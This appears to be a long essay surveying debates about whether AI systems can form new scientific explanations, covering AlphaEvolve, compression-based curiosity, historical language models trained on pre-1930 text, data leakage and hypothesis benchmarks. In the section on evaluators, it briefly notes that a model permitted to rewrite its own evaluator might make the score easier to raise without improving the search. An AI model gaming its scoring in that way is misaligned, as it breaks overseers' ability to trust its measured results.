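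The two cases show that a model trained on publications lacks some of what experts know, and that it may be bad at deciding which strangers deserve attention. But people can have ideas without hearing them from others. Einstein thought of the falling man while working at a patent office, although he wasn't intellectually isolated, since he and Solovine had belonged to the same discussion group. People could also find the right position for the capacitor by building lasers, and an AI system with a laboratory could do that too. Collins and Thorne themselves can imagine placing a model in a community of physicists to learn from their conversations, though they think it would first need something like an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

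One could check whether specialists ever adopt a concept that an AI system introduced because existing language was inadequate. If they did, that would count against Collins, but if they didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because physicists who ignore papers by unknown authors might ignore the system's papers for the same reason.

Collins and Thorne make a more specific prediction about puzzles. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. Later models solved it. Collins and Thorne attribute this to people having since written about the altered puzzle, or to corrections by developers, rather than to better reasoning. They then invented another version, on which models and people gave starkly different answers. They expect later models to solve that one too, so their view has to be tested on new variations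 that nobody has discussed, where a model's success could refute it.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026), a reply to Zahavy, provides some evidence of this kind. It takes problems with a standard answer from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and adds constraints that rule that answer out. In the main version, three of the fourteen models gave the standard answer in 106 of 108 calls without the constraints, and a correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls with them. So these models don't just repeat the most familiar answer. However, they were given the constraints, while Einstein had to find his own.

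### Believing something before the evidence is in

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, also think that a model's dependence on past text limits it. They argue that people can believe something that existing data doesn't support, or even seems to contradict, and then produce new data that supports it. They call this gap between evidence and belief a data-belief asymmetry.

Their main example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in a flight attempt in 1896. In 1903, about two months before the Wrights' first powered flight, an aircraft built by the scientist Samuel Langley crashed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. Wilbur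 Wright wrote that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible".

The Wrights asked why the earlier attempts had failed and divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. LeConte had looked at the weight of birds, but the Wrights studied how birds position their wings in a turn. They built a wind tunnel to compare wing shapes and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overestimated lift.

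This is a good description of how people use a conjecture to decide what to measure. It is less clear that the Wrights went against the evidence. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before the one that killed him, and those were evidence too. LeConte's mistake was to generalise from the weight of birds without a theory of what keeps them in the air. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which an apparently delusional belief turned out to be true. Most such beliefs are false, so an examiner can't give a model credit merely for disagreeing with experts.

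Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything people had written by 1633. They say it would reject Galileo's view that the Earth goes around the Sun as delusional, because most of its training texts put the Earth at the centre. This may well be true of its first answer, but the model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so it could continue a Copernican argument after several pages of one. The majority view affects what a model says by default much more than what it can work out when asked. Reinforcement learning can also reward an uncommon answer for being correct. Evans (2026) reports in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* that reasoning models explore a wider range of hypotheses than models without that training.

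Felin and Holweg were writing about the AI of 2024, and they allow in a footnote that future systems might reason as people do. A model that can run experiments is no longer limited to past text, because it can collect new data. If their argument holds for such a model, the model will choose what to vary without a theory of what matters, and it will trust published figures. Someone could test this by giving a model a simulated wind tunnel and a table of lift measurements for an unfamiliar kind of wing, with some of the measurements wrong, and seeing whether it works out which ones to distrust.

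## The view that generating and testing guesses is enough

Some people think conjecture never involves more than generating guesses and testing them, as the Wright brothers did when they compared wing shapes in their wind tunnel and used what worked. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, one reader wrote, "Creativity is just search." On this view, a program that proposes varied candidates and discards the failures is already conjecturing and criticising. If it does so badly, engineers have to make it more efficient but don't have to discover a missing ingredient.

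Some of Deutsch's own statements give this view some support. In *Creative Blocks* he quotes Popper's description of learning as "the method of trial and the elimination of error", and in 2019 he granted that a person's quest for understanding is, in the broadest sense, a search through a space of ideas. But as another reader replied on LessWrong, defining sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms isn't very useful. There are far too many arrangements to try. Defending the view therefore requires examples of systems that search well, and some have appeared since 2023.

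### How AlphaEvolve searches

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with a program that evaluates its suggestions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which works the same way on a larger scale.

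A user gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, which can be very crude, and a scoring function. The scoring function runs any candidate program and returns one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to make as large as possible. Someone looking for large networks with a certain property, for instance, would write a function that runs the candidate to get a network, checks that it has the property, and returns its size. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

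1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, together with their scores, and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The model writes a change to the parent's code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. If the result is promising, the new program goes into the database and can become a parent itself.

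The database also preserves some variety, so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers. The school method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method with fewer that worked for ordinary or complex numbers and could also be used repeatedly on larger matrices.

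It changed search programs rather than guessing the 48 multiplications directly. These programs start from random numbers and adjust them until they form a valid method. The evaluator ran each program from several starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how often it reached that number. Since this kind of search gives approximate answers, the researchers had the evaluator round every number to the nearest whole or half, so that only exact methods counted.

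The model improved a standard starting program through 15 successive changes. The improved version added random noise, sometimes replaced values at random, and penalised numbers that were far from a whole or half number. Some of these changes look like small conjectures with a reason attached. In a code comment, the model wrote that starting from smaller numbers would "encourage finding low-rank solutions", meaning methods with few multiplications. But the evaluator scored only the program, not the reason, so if the change helped for some other reason, a wrong explanation was kept along with it. To test whether the model understood its improvement, an examiner could ask it to predict on which other problems the change would stop helping.

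FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from a language model, and larger models didn't improve its results. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it does better with better models. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, calls the drop from millions to thousands remarkable and unexpected. The designers also changed other things, such as how much they show the model of earlier attempts. The comparison is still some of the best evidence for the search view, because it suggests that ordinary training makes a model better at guessing. The method also doesn't depend on anything secret. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version of the loop matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

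Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One of the problems is to fit as many balls as possible around a central ball of the same size, so that they all touch it and none overlap. In three dimensions, the maximum is 12. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 balls, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Mathematicians had proved only that the maximum is below 869.

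Davis, who stresses that he isn't a mathematician, doubts that this was very valuable. One of the papers that had reached 592 was a 26-page general study of geometric symmetries, with one paragraph on the 11-dimensional case. He suspects that such work is more fruitful than an arrangement that a program found by trial. The difference resembles the one between the Saros and the theory of orbits. A study of symmetry can explain why so many balls fit, and the explanation may apply in other dimensions. AlphaEvolve's evaluator only counted balls, so it couldn't have rewarded an explanation.

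### Discovery as progress in compression

AlphaEvolve needs a user to tell it what to improve. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed a score that would work for any subject. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, treats explaining observations as compressing them. Newton's law of gravity is a short piece of code, and it greatly shortens the record of every falling apple. An observation is interesting for as long as the observer is still learning to compress it:

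I(D, O(t)) ∝ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t

Here D is the data and O(t) is the observer at time t. B measures how simple the data are for that observer, so it rises as the observer needs fewer bits to store them. I, the interestingness, is the rate at which B rises. A program built on this idea gets a reward equal to the number of bits it has just saved, and Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery.

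Suppose an observer has recorded whether an eclipse was possible in each of 2,230 lunar months, or ten Saros cycles. For simplicity, the pattern repeats exactly. At one bit per month, the record takes 2,230 bits. Once the observer notices the repetition, it only has to store one cycle of 223 bits and an instruction to repeat it, which might take 50 bits. The total is now 273 bits, so the reward is 1,957, the number of bits saved. Next, the observer notices that the gaps between eclipse possibilities are always five or six months, so it can store each of the 38 gaps in a cycle as one bit. With 50 bits for this rule and 50 for the repeat instruction, the total falls to 138, for a reward of 135. After that, the observer gets no more reward from the table and becomes bored with it.

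On this record alone, the table would count as a great discovery, but the theory of orbits that explains it would earn almost no reward. The theory requires the length of the lunar month, the 173-day interval, a starting date and instructions for combining them, which together could easily take 138 bits.

Schmidhuber could reply that his observer stores everything it has ever seen, and that the same theory of gravity also shortens the records of planets and apples. This is a good reply, since an explanation is valuable partly because it covers many cases at once. The reply is weaker when an old theory already predicts nearly everything, which was Zahavy's criticism of compression in the case of general relativity.

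Schmidhuber's score has an important advantage over AlphaEvolve's, because it gives a program a way to choose its own problems. It rewards the program for improving its predictions. The program gets no reward in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it sees, or in front of a screen of random noise, where it can never predict anything, so it has reason to look elsewhere. An early version from 1990 rewarded prediction errors instead, which would have kept a program watching the noise. A program with the later score looks for experiments from which it expects to learn the most. Its problems change while its final goal stays the same, which is the arrangement Pinker defended against Deutsch.

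The formula doesn't help anyone make the guess, though. No general method finds the shortest program for a given set of data. The digits of π look random to a statistical learner. A very short program produces all of them, but somebody has to think of it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his framework specifies a creative system's objectives but not how to achieve them.

### Judging machines as we judge people

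Another argument for the same side is based only on what language models do, regardless of how they work. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the *Nature* commentary that Salvaggio disputes, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) point out that we judge whether other people understand by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. They think we should judge language models in the same way.

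In the University of California's account of the commentary, Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test in March 2025, judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would be unfair because hardly anyone reaches it.

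This is a difficulty for the missing-ability claim. If creating explanations means doing what Einstein did, most people lack general intelligence. If small explanations count, as Deutsch thinks, he needs to show that language models also fail at tasks like working out why a car won't start, and it is much less obvious that they do.

Most of the evidence that Chen and colleagues list doesn't show an ability to conjecture and explain. An olympiad problem has a known answer, and a program can pass for a person in conversation without explaining anything. Their reply to critics who say that language models have no model of the world is more relevant. They argue that having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An examiner who wants to tell an explanation from a table asks for the same kind of prediction.

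The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises an old objection to such arguments in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. In principle, a large enough look-up table could contain a suitable reply to anything a judge might type. Nobody would call the table intelligent, though they might say that of the people who filled it in. Maudlin concludes that it matters how an answer came about. We can infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know that the person used a human brain and didn't cheat with a phone, but we know nothing similar about a computer.

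Maudlin is right that behaviour doesn't prove intelligence. But his objection is weaker when the behaviour consists of a new explanation, because somebody has to think of an explanation before they can put it in a table. If a system produces an explanation nobody had thought of, it didn't look it up. His objection then depends mostly on whether the idea was new to the system, which an examiner can investigate.

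Chen and colleagues accept that language models don't form independent goals. They compare the models to an oracle that answers correctly but only when asked, and they think such an oracle would still be intelligent. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Will Conner, thinks they reach this conclusion too quickly, since one can plausibly hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the commentary, objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Deutsch, who expects an AGI to choose its own aims, could accept nearly all the evidence in the commentary and still reject its conclusion.

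### Does the evaluator need the missing ability?

Novikov and colleagues write in a diagram of AlphaEvolve that the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". They call the need for an automatic evaluator a limitation, because it excludes tasks that require manual experiments. Deutsch argued in 2012 that this kind of limitation makes the approach unworkable for explanations.

Deutsch's example is a program meant to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. The programmers could list acceptable explanations and wait for the program to produce one of them. But that explanation wouldn't be new, because the programmers would already have thought of it. Deutsch also considers evolving a program by keeping the candidates that do best in a Turing test. He says this can't work either, because the judges need the ability that the program is supposed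 to acquire.

Experience with AlphaEvolve partly supports him. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use the system, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. So people did some of the conjecturing while they were writing the evaluator.

A program can check whether a mathematical proof is correct even if it is far too simple to find an interesting proof itself. Deutsch's argument assumes that a judge must be able to do what it judges, so in mathematics that assumption is false. Such programs confirmed several of the proofs AI systems used to settle famous open problems in 2026. But they can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving, or whether its proof helps anyone understand it better.

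Outside mathematics, comparing theories with data can replace some human judgement. The reader on *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* replied that a computer can compare theories of dark matter with existing measurements, without any human judge. This can reject theories, but it's less useful for choosing among those that remain. A list of how much unseen matter to add to each galaxy could fit every measurement and explain nothing. An evaluator could rule out that list by penalising length, but this wouldn't rule out the Saros eclipse cycle, which is short. New experiments can separate theories that fit the old data equally well, if somebody knows which experiments to do.

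Another participant in the discussion pointed out that an evolutionary search also has to recognise intermediate progress. A matrix method with 50 multiplications is clearly closer to the goal than one with 55. But a half-finished explanation may score worse than the theory it will eventually replace, and the evaluator would then discard it. Einstein's ten complicated equations, for example, might have scored worse than Newton's law.

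Language models can also criticise each other's guesses. AlphaEvolve can already use a model to grade qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the simplicity of a program. A model could similarly check whether an explanation is hard to vary. We would need to test how well models do this, but even a mediocre critic could help if it removed more bad explanations than good ones. However, a search through thousands of candidates may find the ones that the critic wrongly rates highly.

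Biological evolution is also a counterexample to Deutsch's 2012 argument, as a participant in the same discussion pointed out. It produced people by selecting for survival and reproduction, with no judge who understood anything. Deutsch hardly denies that this could happen again. In his 2019 essay, he considered evolving an AGI from ape-like programs in a virtual world and objected mainly that it would cause vast suffering. So the evaluator doesn't need to be able to conjecture and explain. However, AlphaEvolve produces answers to one problem at a time rather than minds that can explain, and evolution took much longer than any engineer can wait.

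A better argument is Deutsch's point that people revise their aims as they search. With AlphaEvolve, users do this outside the program when they look at the results and rewrite the evaluator. The users and AlphaEvolve together seem to do what Deutsch describes, but AlphaEvolve alone doesn't. An engineer could also let a model rewrite the evaluator, but the model might make the score easier to raise without making it a better guide for the search. There would have to be some way to tell such changes from real improvements.

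### What failure would embarrass this view

Defenders of search can always blame a failure on too short a search. The LessWrong reader of 2012 thought that even completely random hypotheses would work, just not very efficiently. This may be true with an unlimited budget, but then no result could count against the claim, so a fair test has to fix the budget beforehand.

One could test this view by giving a system an eclipse record like the Babylonian one, measurements of where the Sun and Moon were, and a score for predicting eclipses. The sky would have to be invented, because present models have read about the real Moon. The system could make a million guesses, probably far more than ancient astronomers made, and use any data, critics and simulated experiments. The examiner would then ask what would happen if the plane of the moon's orbit were different. If such systems kept improving their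 eclipse tables without finding the orbits, even as models and budgets grew, while students with the same data did find them, then generating and testing guesses would not be enough.

The argument in the commentary by Chen and colleagues could fail for a simpler reason. They credit language models with general intelligence because the models do what intelligent people do. If models that pass doctoral exams regularly failed to explain things that children can, such as why an unfamiliar toy has stopped moving, then judging them as we judge people would lead us to conclude that they lack general intelligence.

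## Models trained only on old texts

Besides inventing a sky, researchers can test a model on a real discovery that it hasn't read about. A historical model is a language model trained from scratch only on texts written before a chosen date, called its knowledge cutoff. In a rediscovery test, such a model gets the evidence that scientists had at the time and has to find what they found next.

### What Hassabis proposed

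The best-known proposal for such a test comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. At the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February 2026, a moderator asked him what capability would make him say that AGI had arrived. He suggested training a system with "a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did (IISc transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026). He thought today's systems clearly couldn't. *DeepMind CEO* (Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports nearly the same words from a summit in New Delhi that week, so he may have said it twice. The idea dates back to at least 2025, as *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) cites a *TIME* profile of Hassabis from that year for it.

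Another version moves the cutoff to 1901 and tests whether a system can produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report from October, dates this version to February 2026 as well. But the institute's transcript mentions only the 1911 cutoff and general relativity, so the report has probably mixed up two versions. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis has shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years. If he still uses his own test for AGI, he expects a system to pass it by about 2029.

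The choice of year changes what the test measures. By 1911, Einstein had published the equivalence principle, his starting point for general relativity, and used it to predict that gravity bends starlight. A model that had read everything up to 1911 could therefore skip the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take. The 1901 version leaves more for the model to guess. (In practice the difference may be smaller, because Einstein wrote in German and the largest historical models have read mostly English.)

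In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a more general test of whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs. The system can ask for experiments, and people turn down any that would have been impossible at the time. This seems like an improvement, because a model that only has old books can't run an experiment to find out, for example, whether dimmer light knocks slower electrons out of a metal.

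### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to the 1901 version. His model, Machina Mirabilis or GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). He trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

After training on old texts, a model only continues text, so it needs further training on examples before it answers questions. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned from answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models had been trained on texts that cover relativity. Even if none of their answers mentioned it, GPT-1900 could have learned modern ways of framing a problem from them.

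Hla's prompts then listed experimental observations together with the assumptions of classical physics. The science writer Philip Ball reported the results in a *Nature* feature, which *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarised for a Chinese newspaper in September. Most attempts failed. The model produced plausible physical language but mostly imitated the phrases of its period. Occasionally it gave a more interesting answer. It once suggested, about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, that light breaks up into many independent pulses.

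This resembles Einstein's idea of 1905 that light comes in packets, but it lacks the part that explains anything. Einstein proposed that each packet has energy hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is Planck's constant. An electron absorbs one packet and spends an amount W on escaping from the metal, so the fastest electrons leave with energy

K = hν − W

It follows that dimmer light of the same colour knocks out fewer electrons but not slower ones, and that light below the frequency W/h knocks out none at all, however bright. Nothing like this follows from "independent pulses". The model also didn't need to invent the phrase, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century textbooks explained that theory before rejecting it. Asking the model what happens when the lamp is dimmed would help to show whether it had an explanation or was repeating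 Newton's idea.

The cutoff also made the task harder than Einstein's. Philipp Lenard found in 1902 that the electrons' speed doesn't depend on the brightness of the light, so a model with a 1900 cutoff can only get this from the prompt. Hla has also released a companion model that fits the problem better. *GPT-1905* describes training it on about 40 billion tokens from digitised books and newspapers published before 1905, which cover Planck's early work but not special relativity.

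In other ways the prompts made the task much easier. Hla gave the model the thought experiment of the lift, which became an important source of general relativity. Whatever the model then says about gravity and acceleration, it didn't have to think of the lift itself. The list of classical assumptions also helps. In 1905, much of the difficulty was noticing that everyone assumed a single time shared by all observers. If a prompt lists that assumption and the model only has to decide which one to drop, the task requires selective abduction rather than creative abduction.

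Among many answers, a few will resemble modern physics by chance, and a reader who knows about photons will pick them out, like the user in Sutton's example who chooses one of twenty pictures. Hla is cautious about what his model showed, and that seems right. The experiment gives no good evidence of conjecture, and the model was so small that its failures are only weak evidence that AI systems can't conjecture.

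### Keeping the future out

A historical model can pass a rediscovery test only if later knowledge hasn't leaked into its training text, which is hard to guarantee.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The sources include books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Modern text can get in when a library has recorded the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a newer introduction or footnotes. The team built a classifier to detect telltale sequences of words and removed the documents it flagged. Even so, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains some details of the Second World War, the United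 Nations and the division of Germany.

One way to measure leakage is to see how much a description of an event surprises the model. If the model gives a text of n bytes the probability p, its surprise per byte is

−log₂(p) / n

A text of 100 bytes with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ scores 1 bit per byte, and a less probable text of the same length scores higher. Levine and colleagues calculated Talkie's scores for nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

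So the cutoff had an effect. But an average over thousands of events would hardly change if the training data included one stray article about a particular discovery, and that article would be enough to invalidate a test of whether the model can rediscover it.

Luo and colleagues add a stricter check. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, on about two and a half passes through a collection of 54 billion tokens. They then measured models' surprise at 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. Surprise again rose around each historical model's cutoff but stayed roughly flat for a modern model. They also asked each model to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year, and used another language model as a judge to score the answers. A strict pass required the right year and correct information beyond what the question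 contained, while a relaxed pass required only the information.

The conversational version of Talkie passed 34.5% of events from before its cutoff on the strict standard and 53.3% on the relaxed one. For later events, the figures were 0.0% and 0.9%. Of TypewriterLM's two conversational versions, the one that did better on the strict standard passed 6.2% of the earlier events on that standard and 20.3% on the relaxed one. For later events, its figures were 0.1% and 0.6%.

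These very low leakage rates may partly reflect poor recall, since a model that can't recall most of the events it was meant to read about will also fail to recall most of those that leaked in. On the crude assumption that leaked events are as hard to recall as permitted ones, dividing the relaxed scores suggests that about 2% of the later events leaked into Talkie (0.9/53.3) and about 3% into TypewriterLM (0.6/20.3). The true figures would be lower if some relaxed passes were lucky guesses, and higher if leaked events appear less often in the training text than permitted ones, as they probably do.

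Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to their source. A library catalogue may date a journal by the year the series began, so later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 can pass the filter. This kind of leak is especially bad for a test about physics, because scientific journals are long-running. *Nature*, for example, has been published since 1869.

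Neither check tests for leaked physics. A better way to do that is to search the training text for the idea of relativity, which is possible with TypewriterLM because its makers have released the whole collection. Measuring whether a model assigns higher probability to true statements of relativity than to similar false ones is less useful, because the difference could come from either a leak or the anticipation that the test is meant to detect.

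The second stage of training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues first taught Talkie to answer questions with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers, and used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 to smooth out its remaining faults. They admit that this affects its behaviour, and the 7-billion-parameter version ended up talking in numbered lists, in the style of a website. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer only if its words came from one old passage, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". However, Claude wrote the first thousand questions.

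### Why a modern model can't forget on request

Telling a leading model that the year is 1905 would be much cheaper than training a new one on old texts. But *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an instruction doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question.

Instructing a model to answer as a physicist of 1905 only changes which words are likely to come next and doesn't undo its training on texts that take relativity for granted. The model can avoid the word "photon" and still treat the photoelectric effect as the important puzzle and the ether as a dead end. It can seem to reason its way to packets of light, and nobody reading the answer could tell that its training had already supplied the conclusion.

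*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions ask for a missing sentence or phrase as a writer of a given time and background would have put it. The paper compared Talkie, which was trained only on old text, with a twin that has the same design but was trained on the web. When the answer each model gave the highest probability was counted, Talkie got 39.5% of these fill-in questions right and the twin 18.2%. But when models had to write their own answers, the historical ones did much worse than commercial models. So the current models that write well enough for a rediscovery test have already been trained on text that contains the answer.

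### How small the historical models are

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it processes. The table applies this formula to the three historical models and to two modern ones whose developers published the figures. The estimate for GPT-1900 assumes one pass through its training texts.

| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Tokens processed | Operations |
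|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 2019 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 2023 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |

Llama 3.1, already an old model, took nearly 90,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-1900 and nearly 1,900 times as much as Talkie. Even GPT-3, which nobody expected to make discoveries, took about 15 times as much as Talkie.

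The historical models also do badly at much easier tasks than physics research. Luo and colleagues tested them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. On the harder questions, where guessing gets about 25% right, GPT-1900 got 23.9%, TypewriterLM 27.9% and Talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 51.6%. If a model can't answer school science questions better than chance, its failure to find quantum mechanics is almost no evidence about whether language models can conjecture.

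Modern wording explains part of the gap. Luo and colleagues rewrote another test, about how everyday scenes continue, in the style of around 1800. GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, still far higher. Levine and colleagues found that removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap between Talkie and its modern twin.

Poor scans explain some of the rest. All text from before 1931 has to come from paper, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on that software's raw output was only 30% as efficient as training on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software based on language models reads the pages better but sometimes inserts modern facts. Scanning presumably garbles equations more than prose, which matters for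 a model that has to learn physics.

These models also handle long texts poorly. GPT-1905 can process only 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at a time, whereas Einstein's paper on special relativity is about 30 pages long. Yakura and colleagues kept their conversations with Talkie structured partly because it has trouble staying coherent over long ones.

Larger models will help, but the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They planned to release a model on the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September, Yakura and colleagues still counted Talkie among the largest historical models. Unless someone finds a way to learn much more from the same texts, no one will be able to run Hassabis's test on a model comparable to the leading ones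 of 2026.

Defenders of the missing-ability claim can fairly reply that Einstein read much less than these models did. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, from birth to the age of 26, would get through about 1.1 billion words, and GPT-1900 was trained on more than ten times that. So a shortage of text can't be the whole reason it failed. However, people also learn from their senses, from teachers and from experiments, and evolution has shaped their brains. The comparison shows that models trained by present methods need far more text than people do, even to learn school science, but not whether a model that had learned the science could conjecture.

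### Smaller discoveries and fewer hints

Relativity is a poor first test because a model can fall far short of it in many ways that all look the same. Levine and colleagues suggest testing models on inventions and ideas from after 1930, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers of 1936 and Chester Carlson's patent for xerography (photocopying) of 1942. A set of a few hundred, including minor ones, would show how far a model gets and whether larger models get further.

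Researchers have already tried something like this with programming, which didn't exist in 1930. They gave historical models a few short Python programs as examples and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts per problem. The models did far worse than matching models trained on modern text, but improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

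Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, and the program was certainly new to the model. But with 100 attempts and a checker to pick out the correct one, a one-character change is also easy to find by luck. Testing the model on a cipher that needs several coordinated changes would better separate the two explanations.

The hints need a similar check. Researchers could give a model the observations alone, then add the list of classical assumptions, and then the lift, and see at which point it succeeds. They should also include puzzles that led nowhere. One example is N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot reported in 1903. Many others believed they had seen it too, but it didn't exist. Physicists in 1905 didn't know which anomalies would matter, so if a prompt contains only the photoelectric effect and other puzzles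 that later became famous, its author has used hindsight to choose the problem for the model.

Hindsight also affects the marking, whether the judge is a person or a modern model. Letting the historical model choose between written answers would avoid this, but choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Underwood and colleagues found that reasoning models could usually recognise weaknesses in their own answers. Another option is to mix the model's answers with speculative passages about light by nineteenth-century authors, and ask judges which anticipate the photon. If the judges found as many anticipations in the old passages, the remark about independent pulses would be much less interesting.

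## Hypothesis benchmarks built from recent papers, and the problem of leaked answers

Historical models are too weak for most research, but researchers can also give a modern model a rediscovery test. The discovery must come from a paper published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Researchers summarize what people knew before the paper, and the model proposes hypotheses from the summary. The researchers then compare these with the paper's hypothesis, or have judges score them without treating any one answer as correct.

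The answer can leak through the summary, because whoever wrote it had the finished paper. It can also leak through the model's training data, because ideas often circulate before the paper that presents them. Anyone can check the summary by reading it, but checking the training data is much harder because AI companies rarely publish it.

### How HypoArena turns a finished report into a puzzle

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a lot of care over the summary in HypoArena, a July 2026 benchmark described in *Before the Action*. They built its 988 cases from documents by experts: 244 papers in biomedicine, 218 in machine learning and 163 in social science, plus 114 quarterly company filings with analysts' comments, 146 accounts of computer failures and 103 official accident reports.

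OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 reads each finished document and writes the context given to the tested models. For a research paper, it runs a date-limited search for earlier literature and merges the results into a survey of the field. For an accident report, it keeps the timeline, readings and alarms but cuts every statement about causes. It also extracts the document's hypothesis, which the tested models don't receive. An auditing agent checks that the context doesn't reveal this hypothesis and that both the document and the context support it. If a draft fails, GPT-5.4 must revise it.

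Zhong and colleagues illustrate the task with a sudden server failure. An item of this kind might look as follows (the details here are invented):

- Context: At 14:05, an online shop's servers begin to return errors. Memory use on three of the eight servers has risen steadily since an update that morning. The payment service's log stops at 14:03. Engineers restart one server, which works for forty minutes and then fails again.
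- Task: Propose several distinct hypotheses and give the evidence for each.
- Possible answers: The update introduced a memory leak, so the program keeps claiming memory without releasing it. Or two services are deadlocked, each waiting for the other to finish.
- Hidden from the model: what the engineers concluded.

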